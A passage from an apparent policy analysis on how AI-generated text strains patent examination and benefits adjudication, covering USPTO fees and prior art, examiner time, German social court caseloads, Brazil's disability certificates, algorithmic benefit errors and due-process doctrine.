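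Applications with thousands of claims are unlikely to become common, because the office charges $200 for every claim beyond the 20th. An applicant with 1,000 claims would owe an extra $196,000, or $39,200 with the largest discount for small inventors. Qualitative flooding is more likely in descriptions and replies to rejections, because an applicant can write a description of up to 100 pages without paying more and can answer a rejection at any length. Examiners have already complained about long and complicated amendments, according to Patent Progress.

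Squires told Congress about filers who submit large numbers of applications without paying and have no intention of pursuing a patent. Fees don't deter these filers. A fraud unit set up in 2025 deals with them, but the office has to process their applications first.

### When AI text counts as prior art

AI also adds to the published material that examiners must search, which should make patents harder to get. In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben launched All Prior Art, a website that recombined phrases from existing patents into millions of descriptions of new devices so that nobody could patent them. Most were nonsense, but capable AI can write plausible ones. A company could use it to publish thousands of variations on a competitor's product and block the competitor's next patents.

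Under US patent law, a text doesn't need a human author to count as prior art, but it must have been publicly accessible before the application's filing date. Courts ask whether an interested person with ordinary skill could have found the text with reasonable diligence. In 1986 the Federal Circuit held that a single doctoral thesis counted as prior art because a German university library had indexed it in its catalog. Three years later it held that student theses at Reed College did not count because the only index listed them by author's name.

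By this standard, a million AI-written descriptions on a site that no search engine covers probably don't count, and a private conversation with a chatbot certainly doesn't. But better search tools expand what a diligent person can find. An AI agent that can read an unindexed archive in an afternoon weakens the Reed College argument, just as it weakens the practical obscurity of scattered court files.

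A publication can prove that an invention is not new only if it is enabling, which means that it would let a skilled person make the invention without undue experimentation. A sentence proposing a phone battery that lasts a year would not stop anyone from patenting one that works. However, examiners may presume that a publication is enabling, and the applicant must then prove otherwise. That could take thousands of dollars of laboratory work, even if the text cost less than a cent to generate. Text that is not enabling can still help show that an invention is obvious, based on whatever it does teach.

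The presumption was reasonable when most technical authors had some grounds for believing what they wrote. The office or the courts could drop it for publications that report neither a test nor a working example. This rule would treat human and AI speculation alike, so nobody would have to prove whether a person or an AI produced it.

### Obvious to whom

An invention is unpatentable if it would have been obvious to a "person having ordinary skill in the art", an imaginary worker who knows all the prior art in the field. Courts decide what this worker can do by looking at facts such as the education of real workers in the field, the problems they meet and the speed of innovation. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) the Supreme Court added that the worker has ordinary creativity and can fit known pieces together. If real engineers now routinely use AI to do this, more inventions become obvious even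 though the statute hasn't changed.

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, extends this reasoning in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019). He argues that once a field normally uses AI, the imaginary worker should be assumed to use it too, and that once machines do most of the inventing in that field, the machine should replace the worker as the standard. Judges could then ask whether a machine in common use would reproduce the invention, which is easier to test than what an imaginary worker would have thought. As the machines improve, fewer inventions would qualify for patents, until almost none did. Abbott accepts this result because society has little reason to grant a monopoly on something anyone could get by asking a machine.

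The most serious difficulty with Abbott's proposal is that an invention can be easy to think of and still very expensive to bring to market. An AI might suggest a drug molecule in a minute, but testing it in patients can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies would pay for the tests if a rival could copy the drug at once. Abbott proposes rewarding such work in other ways. US drug law already does this to some extent by giving a new chemical drug five years of protection that doesn't depend on a patent. It is doubtful whether five years is enough, and most industries have nothing similar.

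His test would also be hard to run fairly. A model trained after the filing date may have descriptions of the invention in its training data, so the patent office would need to keep models with earlier cutoff dates. The examiner could also give away the answer in the question. For example, asking for a hinge that uses magnets to close silently already supplies the idea of magnets. And if a model produces the invention in three of 100 attempts, that doesn't clearly show the invention is obvious, since a real engineer would have had to pick the three good answers out of the 100.

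Some critics rely on a provision in the patent statute that the way an invention was made may not count against its patentability. This protects inventors from losing a patent because they used AI, but it doesn't stop the law from recognizing that AI has made others in the field more skilled. A better legal objection is that the standard concerns *ordinary* skill. If only three drug companies have a powerful model, the law shouldn't assume that the imaginary worker of ordinary skill has it too.

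In April 2024 the patent office asked the public whether AI-generated text should count as prior art when no human had reviewed it, whether the presumption of enablement should apply to such text, and how the availability of AI should affect the level of ordinary skill. It also asked whether the "person" of ordinary skill has to be human. In November 2025 it issued guidance on a different question, who counts as the inventor. The office treats AI as a tool, much like laboratory equipment, so a person who conceives an invention with AI's help can patent it.

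The guidance nevertheless strengthens the moderate version of Abbott's argument. If AI is ordinary equipment for the applicant, it is hard to see why the imaginary worker should be assumed to lack it. There is perhaps a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 the Federal Circuit, or the patent office in a precedential decision, will treat generative AI as part of ordinary skill in some field, and less than a 5% chance that either will make a machine the standard.

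### Less time, more patents

A tougher standard makes no difference if examiners don't have time to apply it. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, two law professors, studied the effect of time in a 2017 article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. They used the fact that examiners get less time per application as they move up the office's pay scale. Each promotion cuts the hours by about 10% to 15%, according to Wasserman's *Responses to Questions for the Record*. An examiner who starts with 25 hours per application and loses 12% at each of three promotions ends up with 17.

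Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after these promotions, rather than comparing strict examiners with lenient ones. After a promotion, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Promoted examiners have more experience, which could explain some of this. But experience builds gradually, while the hours allotted to each application fall at once, and the changes came with the promotions. Senior examiners are also supervised less, which may account for part of the effect in the higher grades.

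Suppose AI raised patent filings by 30%, from 475,000 a year to 617,500, and the office hired nobody. If examiners still spent 18 hours on each application, the backlog would grow by 142,500 applications a year. To keep it from growing, the office would have to cut the time to less than 14 hours, a reduction of 23%. Giving every examiner two promotions without any more experience would cut the time by about as much, and Frakes and Wasserman found that promotions lead to more patents of lower quality.

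Managers under pressure will probably choose the second course, at least in part. Applicants and Congress can see the backlog every month, but a wrongly granted patent may do no visible harm for ten years, until its owner sues someone. Granting a patent also ends the examination, whereas a refused applicant can pay for another round, known as a request for continued examination. These requests have "ballooned", according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*, partly because the office worked through so many new applications. The headline backlog doesn't include them.

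The office's recent behavior largely fits this reasoning. GAO found that, to reduce the backlog, the office cut examiners' training and required them to review more applications. Examiners can earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality, according to Patent Progress. Unless fewer examiners leave, GAO expects the office to miss its backlog target of 599,000 applications until at least 2031. People GAO interviewed thought the extra workload could lead more of them to leave.

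The fee system may also encourage the office to grant patents. The office recovers about half of its examination costs later, through maintenance fees, which owners pay only if they get a patent and keep it in force. Wasserman told senators that the office grants more patents when its fee income falls short. According to USPTO, a study it commissioned found that its fee structure doesn't affect decisions to grant patents. Both could be right if the incentive matters only when money is tight. Examiners, who decide the cases, also have no personal stake in maintenance fees.

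### What AI search has achieved so far

AI can help recover some of the lost time. The office has offered examiners AI search tools since 2021 and in July 2025 made them mandatory for every application. From October 2025 to April 2026 it also ran a pilot called ASAP!, which sent applicants an automatic list of possible prior art before an examiner began work. An applicant who sees at that stage that a document defeats the claims can narrow them or abandon the application, which saves time for both applicant and examiner.

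Squires credited AI with reducing reliance on contractors and bringing more foreign prior art into the record, but he gave no figures for either. According to Patent Progress, some examiners have complained that the search tools make examination longer. This is plausible, since a tool that finds 40 relevant documents instead of 10 gives the examiner more to read.

Design patents, which protect how a product looks, show the most encouraging results. Examiners use an image search tool called DesignVision in every design search. Between January 2025 and May 2026 the backlog of designs fell from 86,453 to 62,166, according to USPTO's *Strong progress continues on design patent examination* (2026), and the wait for a first response fell from 16.9 months to 14 within a single fiscal year. The office was pushing for more output throughout, so how much the tool contributed is unknown. The results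 also may not carry over to other kinds of patent, because comparing pictures is much simpler than deciding whether three chemistry papers together make a new compound obvious.

*USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, believes AI agents could shorten the review process to one year. Given what AI could do by late 2026, this may be realistic for the search and the first draft of a rejection. Whether patents get better depends on how managers use the hours saved. If a tool saves five hours and the office then assigns five more hours of work, the backlog shrinks but each examiner is as rushed as before.

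The patent office could test how many examination hours it can safely cut, if any. It could give the same 500 applications to examiners with and without the new tools, vary the hours they have, and ask a panel of senior examiners to look for prior art that each group missed.

### Raising the price

The patent office can set its own fees, which federal courts mostly cannot do. USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) explains that the office may use individual fees to serve policy goals, but that all patent fees together may only recover its total patent costs. In the earlier example, AI made drafting $7,000 cheaper. To offset that, the office would have to raise its $2,000 basic fee to $9,000. With 475,000 applications a year, it would collect another $3.3 billion, far more than its costs could justify.

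Wasserman's testimony includes a proposal that would get around part of this limit. She proposed raising examination fees to cover the full cost of examination and abolishing the fee for issuing a patent. She wanted to remove the patent office's incentive to grant patents, but the change would also make weak applications more expensive at the start. Since later fees now pay for about half of the examination cost, the initial fees would have to at least double, to $4,000 or more. The office could lower maintenance fees to keep its total income from rising. Small inventors would need to keep their discounts, because many can't pay before they have a patent to show investors.

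Charging more for longer applications is easier to defend than raising fees for everyone, because longer applications cost more to examine. Issa raised the idea of tiered fees for long or complex applications. The patent office could also limit the length of replies to a rejection, as courts limit briefs. A hard cap on the number of claims would be riskier, since some inventions need many claims and companies could split one application into several.

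The full procedure for changing fees generally takes about two years, according to Kappos, so a proposal that began in January 2027 would take effect around January 2029. The office's power to set fees was also due to lapse on September 16, 2026, according to IPO's *House IP Subcommittee to Hold Hearing on Renewing USPTO Fee-Setting Authority* (2026). Congress extended it in a budget measure that runs only until December, according to Robertson's *Congress advances USPTO fee-setting extension, but House debates reform* (2026). Issa was reluctant to renew it for longer because of a dispute over how the office reviews patents it has already granted, according to McDermott's *Issa Hesitant to Renew USPTO Fee-Setting Authority Amid PTAB Changes* (2026).

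### The response to patent assertion firms

Review after grant came out of the last major adjustment in patent law. In 1998 the Federal Circuit opened the way to patents on business methods carried out by software, and the patent office granted many that were vague or obvious. Patent assertion firms bought these patents and demanded payment from companies that used everyday technology. Sending 100 demands cost a firm little more than sending one, while a company that fought back might spend millions. Many companies paid because it cost less than fighting, just as defendants settle weak claims to avoid the cost of discovery.

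Congress began debating patent reform in 2005 and passed the America Invents Act in 2011. The Act stopped patent owners from suing dozens of unrelated companies in one case merely because all of them had allegedly infringed the same patent. It also let anyone ask a board of technically trained judges at the patent office to cancel a patent on an invention that was obvious or not new. Challengers need less proof before the board than in court, where they must show by clear and convincing evidence that the office made a mistake. Matal (2022), in *The Patent Trial and Appeal Board After 10 Years*, praised the board's expertise in law and technology. Issa said at the March hearing that the appeals court reverses about 12% of the board's decisions, compared with about 35% of patent rulings from trial courts.

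In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an abstract idea does not become patentable just because a generic computer carries it out. The idea in that case was using a middleman to make sure both sides of a trade pay. The ruling let judges reject many software patents near the start of a lawsuit, before the expensive stages. But the Court never defined "abstract idea", so the ruling also put genuine software inventions at risk.

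These measures fit Kerr's theory fairly well, since they made bad patents less profitable after the cost of using them had fallen. But they came 13 and 16 years after the decision that led to these patents, and those already granted stayed in force unless someone challenged them. Issa pointed out that even if every patent granted from tomorrow were perfect, people could keep suing over the old bad ones for up to 26 years, which is the 20-year term plus the six years for which an owner can claim past damages.

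The patent office has since closed much of this route. In 2025 its director took back from the board's judges the decision on whether to hear a challenge. According to Issa, the office used to accept 80% to 90% of challenges and now refuses about 80%. The earlier rate was usually nearer two-thirds, but the office has still gone from accepting most challenges to refusing most. Squires argues that owners who invest in their patents should be able to rely on them, and that challenges should come early. Issa replies that companies often can't know a patent threatens them until someone uses it against them. He mentioned a patent whose owner had asserted it against both Intel, which makes computer chips, and Gillette, which makes razors.

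Issa has the better argument if AI brings in many more applications. An office that examines each one less closely has to correct more mistakes afterwards, and a review costs money only for the few patents worth fighting over. A director can reopen the route as quickly as the office closed it, without waiting for Congress. Changing fees takes about two years and changing the obviousness standard will probably take longer, so accepting more challenges is the fastest of these remedies. There is about a 55% chance that the office will accept at least half of challenges in fiscal 2028.

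## Benefits adjudication

A patent applicant normally pays $2,000 before an examiner opens the file, but a person who applies for disability benefits usually pays nothing. Schmitz and colleagues point out that charging for a welfare application would be illegal in many places. Benefits offices have relied on the effort of applying to keep demand down. If AI removes that effort, they will have more claims to decide and more benefits to pay, because many people who never apply are eligible.

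### From application to court

In the United States, a state office makes the first decision on a Social Security disability claim, mostly from medical records. If it denies the claim, the claimant has 60 days to request reconsideration, a review of the file by another examiner. The next step is a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the Social Security Administration but decides independently. The claimant can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and, after that, to a federal court.

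The table follows 100 applicants through these steps, using approximate rates from the early 2020s.

| Stage | Reach it | Win benefits | Lose and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 100 | 38 | 32 |
| Reconsideration | 30 | 5 | 7 |
| Hearing | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| Appeals Council | 4 | almost none | 3 |
| Federal court | fewer than 1 | few directly, since judges mostly send cases back | – |

Of every 100 applicants, 32 stop after the first refusal and 30 continue, of whom 14 eventually win. Those who stop probably have weaker claims, but if they would win half as often as those who continue, seven or eight of them are missing out on benefits they qualify for. If chatbots persuaded all 32 to continue, the number of reconsiderations would roughly double, and at that success rate the agency would pay about 60 of every 100 applicants instead of 52.

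Germany's appeals process has fewer steps. Job centers pay basic income support to people who are out of work or earn very little. Someone who disagrees with a decision files a written objection and can then sue in a social court, which handles only benefits and related disputes. Claimants there pay no court fees and need no lawyer. In 2025 the job centers received 501,667 objections but only 53,164 lawsuits, according to osna.fm's *Jobless Benefits Disputes and Lawsuits Surge in Germany*. A quarter to a third of objections succeed at least in part (Sell 2026, *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*), so roughly one in seven people whose objections failed went to court. About a third of the lawsuits succeeded at least in part.

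### Administrative burden and take-up

Researchers use the term "administrative burden" for the effort of dealing with the state. Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey divide it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the work of finding out that a benefit exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, records and deadlines. Psychological costs include the stress of the process and the shame of asking for help. AI can reduce all three, including the fear caused by a hostile official letter, but claimants still have to attend medical examinations themselves.

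These burdens can disproportionately deter people who qualify for benefits, though their defenders might hope that they mainly discourage people who don't need the money. In a 2019 article, Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied areas where the US Social Security Administration had closed a local office. Disability applications fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%, so the people who gave up were more likely to qualify than those who still applied. The loss was greatest among people with little education, whom a good chatbot could help most.

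Many governments set their budgets on the assumption that some eligible people won't claim. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its forecasts on past take-up. Suppose a million people qualify for a benefit worth £3,000 a year and 65% of them claim it, at a cost of £1.95 billion. If AI raises take-up to 90%, the cost rises by £750 million. Processing the extra 250,000 claims at £100 each would cost only £25 million. To keep benefit spending at its old level, the government would have to cut the benefit by 28%, to about £2,170.

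The extra workload is a small part of the cost in this example, so AI tools for caseworkers would not solve the financial problem. They could even make it worse, because people would receive their benefits sooner.

### German social courts

Schmitz and colleagues write that some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI, citing a report in Legal Tribune Online, a German legal news site. *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, cites the same report but gives 55% as the rise in urgent applications in North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, and attributes only part of that rise to AI. Ordinary lawsuits there rose by 9.3%, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

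People who can't wait for a full judgment can file an urgent application for a provisional order. At the social court in Duisburg, ordinary lawsuits took an average of 13.65 months in 2025, and urgent applications took 1.65 months. The court received 1,080 urgent applications that year, 53.2% more than in 2024. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) attributes the increase largely to AI. Many applicants had no lawyer, and their submissions were often extremely long and sometimes relied on invented judgments.

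The rest of the country followed the same pattern. A survey by a judges' journal found that ordinary social court lawsuits rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent applications by 47%, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). The increase accelerated in 2026. Sell reports that urgent applications against job centers from January to July were 125% above the same months of 2025, and that they more than doubled in 12 of the 16 states.

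Nobody counts how many of these applications AI wrote, and there are other explanations. The benefits advice groups behind the 2026 figures blame financial hardship and harsher decisions by job centers. They also found that the authorities' errors or omissions were decisive in 51% of successful objections. In Duisburg, a regional authority's policy change on classroom-style assistants for disabled children in daycare led to mostly urgent disputes. The federal government told the Bundestag, the national parliament, that it had no concrete findings on a current increase in AI-written submissions.

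Hardship probably explains part of the increase, but it is unlikely to have doubled urgent applications in a single year. A stricter benefits law can't explain most of the increase, because it took effect on July 1, 2026, after six of the seven months had passed. The judges' association says chatbots sometimes advise people to file an urgent court application before applying to the job center, which would increase urgent cases in particular. AI probably accounts for more than half of the increase in urgent applications, and for much less of the increase in ordinary lawsuits.

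The courts have been much busier than this in the past:

| New cases | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse, all social court cases | 23,289 | 17,067 | 20,330 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, ordinary lawsuits | 80,052 | 60,671 | 66,308 |
| Duisburg, urgent basic income applications | 1,273 | 503 | 728 |

The number of new social court cases nationwide fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to VdK (2026), a large association that represents people in the welfare system. A judge who wanted to restore the old equilibrium could reasonably start from 2016 or from 2024. The courts in the table had room for more cases in 2025 if the baseline is 2016, but were flooded if it is 2024. That room is disappearing. The courts in Hesse received 6,138 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 46% more than a year earlier and a rate of more than 24,000 a year. The state had the same number of judges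 in 2025 as in 2024.

The new cases also take more work. *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, 2026) reports that when judges ask claimants for a missing fact, they get another long AI-written submission with new false references, and that some claimants trust the chatbot's view of the law more than the court's. Yet Hesse's social courts decided urgent cases in 1.2 months in 2025, down from 1.5 in 2024. Ordinary cases took 20.7 months, up from 20, perhaps because judges had to put the urgent ones first. *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026) reports that Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, has warned of a blockage, but Hesse's 2025 figures show strain and no blockage so far.

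Most urgent applications fail when a judge has to rule on them. In Hesse, 53% ended in a ruling, and applicants won at least part of what they wanted in 16% of those rulings. At these rates, Duisburg's 375 additional urgent applications would have led to about 200 rulings, and 32 people would have won at least part of what they wanted. Others would have won a settlement or a concession from the authority. The judges would have done a lot of work for few successful rulings, but those rulings may have let 32 people pay their rent.

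### Brazil and the United States

Brazil faces a different problem with AI-generated text. Its temporary disability benefit covers people who are too ill to work, and many can apply by uploading a doctor's certificate instead of seeing a government doctor. Schmitz and colleagues describe attempts to get the benefit with AI-generated certificates, and the authorities are using AI to detect them. A page limit would not help, because a fake certificate can be short.

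Brazil could examine more people in person. In June 2025 the government cut the longest benefit available on a medical certificate alone from 180 days to 30, though it soon raised the limit to 60 temporarily. The cut was mainly meant to save money, but it also limits what a forger can gain. An in-person examination is one of the few burdens that AI can't remove, and it is hardest on people who are seriously ill or live far from a clinic.

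US Social Security figures through 2024 show no comparable AI effect. Americans filed about 2.9 million applications for disabled-worker benefits in 2010 and fewer than 2 million a year in the early 2020s. The number of people waiting for a hearing fell from more than 1.1 million in early 2017 to about 260,000 in September 2024. The backlog of first decisions grew to about 1.2 million in 2024, but mainly because state offices had lost examiners. The falling share of self-represented plaintiffs in federal Social Security cases doesn't suggest an AI effect either.

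The supply of lawyers may explain much of the difference from Germany. A US disability lawyer takes a share of the back payments and charges nothing if the claim fails, so even a poor claimant with a reasonable case can usually find one. In Germany, a lawyer typically earns about €515, including tax, for an urgent benefits case without a hearing, according to Sell. Germany has about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with more than 11,000 in employment law. AI should increase cases most where people previously had nobody to write for them. US disability claims also depend on medical records, which a chatbot can organize but not honestly create.

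Veterans' claims have risen sharply, mainly because Congress extended benefits in August 2022 to many veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic hazards. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed about 1.7 million disability claims in fiscal 2022 and 2.5 million in fiscal 2024. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decided about 116,000 cases in fiscal 2024, a record. AI may have helped some veterans file claims, but we can't tell from these totals.

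### AI on the agency's side

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, makes the most developed legal argument for letting agencies use AI on this scale. He argues that US agencies have long needed expertise to deal with complex problems, but the more complex their work becomes, the harder it is for courts and the public to check. AI could ease this conflict, because agencies could use it to process large numbers of claims while the people who oversee them use it to examine the decisions.

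Benefits agencies could use AI to make their decisions more consistent. GAO estimated in 2017 that a typical disability claimant's chance of winning a hearing could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. An AI system could read every decision and flag pairs of similar claimants with opposite results, which no human supervisor has time to do. The agency could then send those cases to a second judge.

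AI could also explain each refusal individually. Where a standard letter might say only that the medical evidence does not establish a disability, a better one would say that the file has no evidence of how much the claimant can lift since a back operation in March, and that a note from the surgeon could change the result. Some claimants would then send the missing evidence and others would understand why an appeal was pointless, saving the agency work in both cases.

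Automation can go badly wrong, as it did in Arkansas. The state pays for home care for people with severe disabilities, and nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 it began using an algorithm instead, which sorted people into groups based on about 60 questions. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Nurses could not tell people why their hours had been cut.

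Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the errors came out only in court. The software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, an error that affected hundreds of people. The contractor had installed a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new system because the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice of it.

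One coding mistake hurt so many people because the algorithm applied it consistently. If 50 nurses each misjudge some cases, their errors are scattered and partly cancel out, but a faulty program makes the same error every time. That error is also much easier to correct once someone finds it. But Michigan took two years to stop using a system that accused people of unemployment fraud. The state reviewed more than 22,000 of the accusations made without a human decision and found that 93% were wrong.

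Caputo proposes three safeguards. An agency would keep a file recording each AI system's purpose, tests and versions. A large enough change to the model would require a new legal procedure, just as a change to a rule does. Courts would base their deference on whether the agency had audited its system to a set standard, instead of on its general expertise. The first and third safeguards could have caught the Arkansas error, because a test on 50 people with cerebral palsy would probably have revealed it within a day.

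The safeguards do less to guarantee honest explanations. Arkansas used fixed rules, so an expert could eventually trace how a person had lost 24 hours of care. A modern language model can write a convincing reason for almost any result, whether or not that reason produced it. An agency could test the reason given in a decision letter by changing the relevant fact and running the case again. If the stated reason was a missing surgeon's note, for example, and adding the note does not change the result, then that reason was false.

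### *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court treats benefits that someone already receives as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it ruled that a state must hold a hearing before it stops welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court considered whether the government must also hold a hearing before it stops disability benefits. George Eldridge, who had chronic anxiety and a back condition, lost his benefits after officials reviewed a questionnaire and reports from his doctors. He could get a hearing only afterwards, and the wait was more than a year.

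The Court ruled against him by six votes to two. Judges now use its test to decide how much procedure the government owes. They weigh:

- the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose
- the risk of error under the present procedure, and how far more procedure would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the money and work that more procedure would cost

The Court thought that disability benefits mattered less than welfare, because people do not have to be poor to receive them. It also thought that a hearing would add little, because most of these cases depend on doctors' reports. Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their house and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed.

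One can put the test in rough numbers, although judges do not. Suppose wrongly cutting off someone's benefits does $10,000 of harm, and a hearing beforehand reduces the chance of that mistake from 10% to 6%. The hearing is worth $400 per person. If it costs $600, the Constitution does not require it. If AI lowers the cost to $150 by preparing the file and drafting the decision, the same test requires a hearing.

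An increase in the number of appeals doesn't by itself reverse this result. If twice as many people ask for a hearing and each hearing still prevents $400 of harm at a cost of $150, all of them are worth holding. The balance changes if the additional appeals are so weak that the average hearing reduces the risk of error by only one percentage point, because it is then worth $100, less than its cost. The balance also changes if the agency can't hire more judges, because every hearing then delays someone else's. A court should therefore ask an agency that complains about AI for evidence on the quality of appeals and on delay, as well as their number.

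Statistics on the quality of benefits decisions will be easy to misread. The parties in *Mathews* disagreed about whether the error rate was the share of certain appealed decisions that were reversed (58.6%) or the share of all decisions that were reversed (3.3%). Suppose an agency stops benefits for 1,000 people, 100 appeal and 50 win. With AI, 300 appeal and 90 win. The agency can correctly say that appeals have become weaker, since the success rate has fallen from 50% to 30%, while claimants can correctly say that the known error rate has risen from 5% to 9%. The known error rate matters more for judging the risk of error, because it includes mistakes that nobody used to challenge.

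AI may also weaken the argument for in-person hearings. In *Goldberg*, the Court rejected a purely written process partly because most welfare recipients lacked the education "necessary to write effectively" and could not get professional help. An agency can now argue that anyone with a phone can write effectively. The German experience is a good answer to this, since a long, fluent submission is of little use if it omits the date of the application, which a judge could quickly get by asking.

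### Which way courts will lean

US courts will probably favor less procedure, or at least refuse to order more. The Supreme Court has been cautious about adding procedure since *Mathews*. In *Heckler v. Day* (1984), it overturned an order that set deadlines for disability appeals in Vermont, although the delays were unreasonable. A year later, it applied the *Mathews* test and upheld a Civil War-era law that limited what veterans could pay a lawyer to $10, partly because lawyers would make a simple process slower and more expensive. A judge who accepts that reasoning could easily extend it to chatbots. Judges also dislike telling an agency which technology to buy.

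Courts are most likely to make an exception for better explanations, which cost little and which a judge can order without creating a new kind of hearing. There is about an 80% chance that by the end of 2028 at least one more federal court will find that a benefits agency inadequately explained a decision made with an algorithm or AI. There is perhaps a 10% chance that a federal appeals court will require a new hearing because AI has made hearings cheap, and about a 35% chance that one will cite a surge of AI-assisted appeals as a reason to accept a reduced procedure.

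### Fees or eligibility

German politicians are considering ways to reduce the number of cases. In November 2025, before most of the surge, the state justice ministers asked the federal government to examine limits on requests to reopen final benefits decisions (Justizministerkonferenz, 2025). A year later, they demanded measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee" (taz, November 20, 2026). *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the fee as a contribution that claimants would pay toward such applications. Saxony's courts have received complaints of up to 300 pages, and the state's justice minister is considering a fee for lawsuits (Die Sachsen News, *Bericht*, 2026).

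A fee only for AI-written applications would be unworkable, because courts cannot reliably detect AI text. A general fee of €50 would take about 9% of the €563 a month that a single adult receives for living costs. The court in Hesse suggests legal aid for people who can't pay, as in other German courts. But nearly everyone who sues over basic income would need legal aid, which is available only for cases with a reasonable chance of success. Judges would therefore have to assess almost every case to decide whether the claimant must pay the fee, and would hardly save any time.

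The judges' association has a better idea, an online service that guides people through an application to the court. It could ask whether and when they applied to the job center, and when their rent is due. Anyone who had not applied there would learn that they needed to before a judge saw the case. The states have proposed social court fees before without success, so the chance that Germany will enact a fee by the end of 2028 is only about 35%.

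Fees and forms don't address the larger cost of paying everyone who qualifies. If AI raises take-up substantially, legislatures can raise taxes, reduce the benefit or narrow eligibility, and the last two are often easier. AI can't help a person meet a stricter eligibility rule the way it can help them fill out a longer form.

Arkansas also provides the clearest example of savings that depend on paperwork. In 2018 it required some people on Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, to report 80 hours of work or similar activity a month. About 18,000 lost their coverage within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found that more than 95% of the people subject to the rule already met it or qualified for an exemption. A 2025 federal law requires most states to introduce a similar rule by January 2027.

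If AI agents reported people's hours every month, many who would otherwise lose their insurance over paperwork would keep it, and the government would save less than it expected. Legislators who still wanted the savings would have to demand more hours or cut coverage directly. There is about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 at least one national government or US state will cut a benefit or narrow eligibility and publicly cite higher take-up through AI as a reason. Such a cut would take money from people who had always managed to claim, but voters could see it, unlike the losses caused by paperwork.

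## Whether the law can adjust fast enough

Urgent benefits cases in Germany more than doubled while the state justice ministers were still discussing how to limit them. Other remedies, such as fees, page limits or extra judges, may also come after the number of cases has grown too large for them to be enough.

The table compares the ways of adjusting a legal balance. The times are rough and run from the first formal step to a binding result.

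| Adjuster | Usual time | Dated example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's order | Days to months | A Florida appeals court rejected a lawyer's 2026 filing in September and referred her to the state bar on October 21 |
| Appellate doctrine | Years to decades | Police obtained Google's phone-location data in 2019, and the Supreme Court ruled on it in 2026. The correction on wiretaps took 39 years |
| Federal rule-making | Two to three years, sometimes much longer | People asked for wider electronic filing in 2020, and the rule can take effect in December 2028 at the earliest |
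| Agency guidance | Weeks to years, with no fixed schedule | Britain's information regulator issued advice on AI-written requests in October 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release |
| Statute | Months to many years | California passed AB 1821 within one session, but without its strongest measures. Congress debated patent reform from 2005 to 2011 |
| Budget | Weeks for a small local sum, often a year or more for a national one | Chautauqua County voted the money for a paralegal in July 2026, soon after its law department asked |

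Judges can act quickly because they often need no new rule. In June 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema told lawyers that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, had no plans for standing orders on AI, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Lawyers who cite nonexistent cases there should still expect sanctions. Unlike a national rule, though, a sanction applies to only one lawyer in one case.

Courts with similar powers also move at different speeds. In November, six months after Florida changed its rule on signatures, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member committee to study AI, following an earlier task force. The committee will mostly consider how courts can use AI safely, so Illinois may still be far from adopting any rule about the volume of filings.

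### Seven steps to a federal rule

National rules for the federal courts pass through at least seven steps, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Overview for the Bench, Bar, and Public*:

1. Someone suggests a change in writing, and one of five advisory committees considers it. These committees usually meet twice a year.
2. The Standing Committee, which supervises them, approves a draft for publication. The public normally has six months to comment.
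3. The advisory committee reconsiders the draft a month or two after comments close.
4. The Standing Committee votes again, normally in June.
5. The Judicial Conference, the federal judges' national policy body, normally votes in September.
6. The Supreme Court adopts the rule and sends it to Congress by May 1.
7. Congress has at least seven months to reject or change it. Otherwise the rule takes effect on December 1.

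The whole process usually takes two to three years, though the committees can speed it up when the need is urgent. Much of that time is a wait for the next scheduled step. For the drafts published in August 2026, comments close in February 2027, but the rules can't take effect until 21 months after that. A proposal that misses one of the annual votes will probably be delayed a full year.

The proposal on electronic filing has taken much longer than usual. In 2020 several people asked the rules committees to let self-represented litigants file electronically, partly because the pandemic had made delivering paper documents risky. A working group first met in December 2021, researchers studied court practice in 2022, and interviews with court staff followed in spring 2023, according to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal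 Rules* (2026). The Standing Committee approved publication in June 2026, according to *Usha Jain (20-AP-C)*, the U.S. Courts status page for one of the original suggestions.

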